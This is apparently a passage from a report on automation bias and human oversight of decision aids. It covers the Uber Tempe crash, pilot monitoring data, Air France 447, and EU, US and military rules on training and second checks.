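On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was supervised automation rather than a decision aid in the strict sense, because it steered and braked by itself and gave the operator no recommendation to accept or reject. The operator's job was to notice when the system was failing, so the case bears mainly on omission errors.

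The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, so it was roughly 110 metres away.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, a detail that comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It was too late to stop.
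- About one second before impact, the operator looked up from the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer.

At that speed, a car travels about 20 metres per second and needs about 30 metres to stop under firm braking on a dry road, not counting reaction time. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

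Several other layers of protection had also failed or were missing.

| Layer | State on the night |
|---|---|
| Uber's driving system | Tracked Herzberg but never correctly classified her or predicted her path |
| Emergency braking by that system | Ruled out by design once a crash was unavoidable |
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Switched off by Uber |
| Operator | Looking at her phone |
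| Second operator | Withdrawn when Uber went from two operators per car to one |
| Company oversight of operators | Ineffective, in the NTSB's judgement |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), he called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. Someone who looks only at the probable cause will want better operators, but addressing the contributing factors means changing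 how the company ran its tests.

The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, so more instruction about how the car worked would probably not have helped. A lesson on complacency might have, although understanding a system offers limited protection against boredom. Kahn and colleagues describe a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted missing exits while testing Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls, which he knew was not a recommended use. The Uber operator had even less to keep her alert, since she was on her second lap of a set route and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

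A second operator could have spotted Herzberg, but that would depend on whether they were watching the road or had other work, and laboratory pairs who share monitoring often each check less. A second operator's presence could also have helped, because people are less likely to look at a phone for long stretches with a colleague beside them. The crash shows that one operator was not enough that night, but it does not show how often a second would prevent a collision.

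A camera was also filming the operator. Such footage helps investigators after an accident, but it can prevent one only if someone reviews it and acts on it beforehand, or if software sounds an alarm when the operator looks away.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing on public roads. The braking works whether or not the operator is paying attention, so it makes over-reliance less dangerous, though it does not cure it. Uber also changed its organisation and operations. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the NTSB also called for a federal review of automated test vehicles before they go on public roads.

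In other accidents, what users knew mattered more. Boeing's 737 Max had new software, MCAS, that could adjust the aircraft's flight to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Boeing had not communicated the change well to pilots, who could override the software. They cite an NTSB review which found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the hazard. Uber and Boeing both relied on a person to make up for the automation's failures, but training is a much more promising remedy for the pilots' lack of a proper explanation of the software than for the Uber operator's failure to watch.

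### Captains who fly and co-pilots who monitor

Pooling hundreds of accidents might show which arrangement of people is safest, which a single accident cannot do. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight and the first pilot's actions. Captains and co-pilots usually swap these roles from one flight to the next. In *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, Becker (2024) collected accidents and incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020, excluding those caused purely by technical faults, and could establish who was flying in 841 of the 2,293 cases.

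| | Captain flying | Co-pilot flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 163 | 41 | 80% |
| Other accidents and serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68% |
| Incidents | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71% |

Becker discusses three possible explanations from earlier research. A captain who is flying has less attention left for the wider situation. A co-pilot usually has less experience and so may miss more. A co-pilot may also hesitate to challenge a superior. All three suggest that a second person is a weaker safeguard when checking someone more senior.

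The comparison means little unless captains and co-pilots fly about equally often. Becker assumed that they do, because alternating is standard practice, and tested the assumption on collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should not depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of these cases and the co-pilot in 16. That fits an equal split, but with only 30 cases it also fits captains flying anywhere from about 28% to 66% of the time. Captains are therefore unlikely to fly 71% of flights, but the check could easily miss a smaller imbalance.

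Even if captains and first officers each flew half of all flights, captains might have more accidents because their flights were more difficult. Some airlines and authorities require the captain to fly in certain low-visibility conditions or at certain airports. Becker says such cases are rare, but they can still account for many accidents. Suppose 5% of flights are difficult and ten times as likely as the rest to end in a serious event, and captains fly 80% of the difficult flights and half of the others. Captains would then fly only 51.5% of all flights but about 60% of those with a serious event, even if who was flying had no effect on the risk.

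Becker's classification also increases the captain's share. It counts the captain as flying in 94 events where the co-pilot was flying at first but the captain took over or both pilots ended up using the controls. In three others the captain had handed control to the co-pilot. The captain's share falls to 506 of 841, or 60%, based on who was flying originally. Becker's rule makes sense for finding out whose actions led to the accident, but the original roles are more informative for judging a second person as a safeguard. In many of those 94 events, a monitoring captain did step in and the accident or incident still happened.

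So the imbalance is probably real, but the headline figure overstates the role of monitoring, and harder flights could explain some of what remains. Better evidence that rank matters comes from a 2020 simulator study by Behrend and Dehais, which Becker cites. In it, 62 airline pilots faced a landing they should have abandoned because of the wind. Among those who were monitoring, captains called off the landing significantly more often than co-pilots.

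Becker emphasises that the pattern has lasted despite decades of training in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate, monitor each other and speak up. This training became mandatory in 1995, yet the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020. A rising share does not mean the training failed, however. For example, if training had cut events with the captain flying from 60 to 28 a year and events with the co-pilot flying from 40 to 12, the captain's share would have risen from 60% to 70% while the total fell by more than half. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen since the 1990s, though for many reasons besides training.

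Becker proposes a structural change instead. Airlines would train both pilots to the captain's standard, so that a fully qualified captain was always monitoring and the two could still take turns flying. He prefers this to having captains only monitor, because captains who never flew might lose their skill. The proposal is untested and would be expensive.

None of these events was chosen because a pilot had over-relied on automation, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens. They are relevant to the design of a second check. A hospital may get less protection from having a junior doctor review a consultant's use of an AI tool than from having a consultant review a junior doctor's use.

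### When the automation stops

A pilot who monitors well must still be able to fly the aircraft when the automation shuts off. In June 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The crew's actions then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. The computer had warned them of the stall, but Kahn and colleagues explain that many other alerts made it very hard to understand what was happening. The crew thus failed to act on a correct warning, rather than following a wrong one.

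The accident also raised the concern that Airbus's automation protected pilots so well that they were losing the skill to fly without it, a problem called automation dependency. Unlike automation bias, it can affect pilots who know that the automation has failed.

The member states of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, considered a working paper on the problem in 2019. It proposed that the agency should:

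- assess whether licensing requirements and airline training prepare new pilots to serve as co-pilots,
- develop recommendations for keeping up pilots' manual flying skills,
- set up a panel on training and licensing to take on this work, and
- recommend that states identify automation dependency and take steps to reduce it.

These plans for study and guidance don't show that more manual flying prevents accidents. Manual practice should help in a case like Flight 447, where the autopilot had plainly stopped. It would help less in a case like Tempe, where the operator already knew how to drive. When an aid keeps running but is wrong, the user must notice the error before manual skill can help.

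### The accidents that did not happen

Investigators can follow a single case through every layer of safeguards and show how failures combine. They cannot tell from this how often each layer works, because a safeguard that succeeds usually leaves no accident to investigate.

| | Errors caught by the second pilot | Accidents | Accidents in which the second pilot failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 990 | 10 | 100% |
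| Airline B | 500 | 500 | 100% |

The second pilot is far more valuable at Airline A, but the accident files at both airlines would all show the same failure. Becker's figures have the same limitation. He judged that poor teamwork contributed to 730 of the 834 events he could assess (88%). This shows that teamwork often fails when accidents happen, but not how often it prevents them. He also made some of these judgements himself, knowing how each flight had ended, although a second expert agreed on 30 of a sample of 32.

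Reports of near misses can fill part of the gap. But airlines choose whether to report incidents that cause no damage or injury, and only 59 of Becker's 841 events were classed as incidents. A crew that catches an error early may not think it is worth reporting.

Since 1994, aviation has also studied routine flights through the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers sit behind crews and note how they detect and handle errors. Because the observers see flights that end safely, they can count the errors a crew catches as well as those it misses. Hospitals could similarly observe doctors who use decision aids. The aviation audits are non-punitive, which gives crews less reason to behave differently, but people may still check more carefully when someone is watching.

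## What laws and official policies require

Lawmakers and governments can require safeguards that accident investigators can only recommend. Most of their rules depend on the person who oversees the aid, either requiring training or assuming that a well-informed overseer will catch its errors.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Four of its provisions are directly relevant to over-reliance. All but Article 4 apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many decision aids in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine.

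| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support their staff's AI literacy | Training |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Providers | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Mainly training |
| Article 14(5) | Providers, through measures that bind deployers | Ensure that two people verify certain biometric matches | Second person |
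| Article 26(2) | Deployers | Choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Both |

Only Article 4 applies so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for how providers should comply were late.

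Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 hiring tool indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Organisations previously had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a set level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

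An employer could satisfy the new wording with a course that taught staff very little. It is unclear how much protection this removes, because the evidence that general AI literacy reduces over-reliance was already weak. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who knew a little about AI changed their answers on its advice more often than people who knew nothing. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, so a course could comply while mostly encouraging people to use AI.

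The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters for people who know that an aid is wrong but follow it to protect themselves, and support could include enough time to check. But the article does not define "necessary", so a deployer may believe that giving its overseers a course and a job title is enough.

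### Why awareness may not be enough

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), the provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and that they could find little explanation for why the Act names only this one. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments on the problem and called for safe design as well as training to overcome it, but the final text omits that explanation.

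Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or on only one of those that should bear it. Automation bias depends partly on the screen design and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, tiredness, accountability and the people around the user, which the provider mostly cannot control. For example, a software company can write an excellent warning about automation bias, but it cannot stop a hospital from giving a radiologist too many images to read in a shift.

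Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should oblige deployers to address automation bias too, although the article doesn't mention the term. Their reading is plausible, but courts don't have to accept it. The Act also lets providers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and it requires deployers to follow the instructions that come with the system. A provider could therefore require users, in those instructions, to judge each case before seeing the system's output. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to choose this over a paragraph of warning text, which is cheaper.

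The experiments give little reason to expect a warning alone to help much. In Skitka's crew experiment, even students who received a fuller lesson on automation bias still followed many wrong directives.

The duty could also lead providers to encourage under-reliance. A provider that can be fined for over-reliance but not for under-reliance has a reason to add too many expressions of doubt to its output. If users then reject good advice, the harm falls on the deployer and the people whose cases they decide. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this because they prefer human errors to errors made by leaving the decision to a machine. That preference is easier to defend when the decision is whether to imprison someone than when it is whether to look more closely at a mammogram.

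### Proving that someone over-relied

Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator cannot inspect it directly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must do more than send a notice, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". On their reading, evidence of automation bias could show that a provider failed in its duty.

Evidence of automation bias would be hard to get. One bad decision cannot establish a bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. Repeating the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and no standard test for automation bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and whether the time stamps on their decisions show that they had enough time to check. Experts could use time stamps to identify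 someone who approved a case in two seconds, but not someone who took the usual time and paid little attention, as Cymek's circuit-board inspectors may have done.

In some cases nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system's provider defines fairness as selecting every group at at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result does not meet the provider's definition, but the employer may reasonably regard it as fair. Inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who approved the original list may have trusted the system too much, or may have decided that a difference of one person did not matter.

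Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. This would at least discourage them from relying on a warning alone. But researchers have not settled which remedies work in which jobs, so two experts could read the same research and recommend different remedies.

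The resources needed for testing are another difficulty. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that overseers received training, but finding out whether they catch errors requires an experiment.

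Providers can avoid these duties by declaring that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for example because it is "not meant to replace or influence" an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system more influence than its provider intended. Agudo's experiment supports their objection, since many people who had judged a case correctly changed their answer after seeing the AI's wrong rating.

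Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could make its staff aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Organisations therefore have a reason to change how staff reach decisions, although an outsider would struggle to prove how much a score influenced a decision.

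### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is a structural safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. The officer who ran the search and an immediate colleague could therefore be the two checkers.

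Even if two reviewers work separately, they start from the same match, and a strong resemblance can mislead them both. Detroit's police rules address this weakness better because they require evidence other than the resemblance.

EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the waiver can remove the check where an error does the most harm. Police using live identification in public places still normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

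### Reviewing the oversight before using the tool

Rules against relying "solely" on an algorithm are common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and identifies three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it can satisfy the first kind of rule. The other two require more of the clerk, but neither ensures that the clerk can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

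Green argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for errors by blaming the person who was supposed to catch them.

One proposal would shift the main burden to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

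Green's claim about what people can do is too sweeping. Allegheny County's hotline workers corrected many wrong scores, and in an experiment Green ran with Chen, people were more accurate when they made their own judgment first. But his first stage doesn't depend on that claim, because an agency has even more reason to test its own arrangement if oversight works in some settings and fails in others.

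Such a test need not be large. An agency could have its staff judge 200 past cases, with a wrong recommendation planted in half of them. If they caught 60 of the 100 errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 50% and 69%, though differences between staff would widen that range somewhat. The other 100 cases would show how often they rejected good advice. Seeing so many errors would probably make staff more suspicious than usual, so the agency should expect them to catch a smaller share of errors in normal work.

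The best reply to Green is that institutions also fail and somebody must still judge the individual case. Reviewers may lack expertise, and an agency that wants a tool may present only favourable evidence. A review before launch can also miss faults that appear later, as in Allegheny County, where workers judging individual cases caught many of the errors. Approving a tool for use on thousands of people does not establish that it is right about a particular person, whose circumstances its designers may never have considered.

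Green accepts part of this. He does not want agencies to simply abandon human oversight, and he cites work by Reuben Binns on the role of human judgement in doing justice to individuals. The remaining disagreement is about what an agency must prove before it may rely on that judgement as a safeguard.

### American agencies and military forces

The US government has moved some way towards Green's first stage. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

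This list combines training with structural safeguards, and appeals let affected people point out errors that officials missed. But agencies largely assess themselves, and their chief AI officers can waive the practices in particular cases. The memorandum does not require the public approval that Green proposes. Testing an AI system before use also doesn't show whether its operators will notice when it is wrong.

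The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, relies more heavily on training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of West Point cadets, quotes its provision that states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Including those who approve its use is sensible, since a commander who trusts a system too much can undo the caution of a well-trained operator.

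Little evidence supports relying on training here. The West Point comparison cannot show that training explains the cadets' better results, and a course aimed only at automation bias could worsen the kind of algorithm aversion found among Israeli soldiers. Better training would have addressed only part of what went wrong in the Patriot shootings.

A May 2025 draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which the West Point study also quotes, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, but leaves the choice of remedy open. To detect the bias, a government would have to measure how often its personnel followed wrong advice before deciding whether to retrain them or change the procedure.
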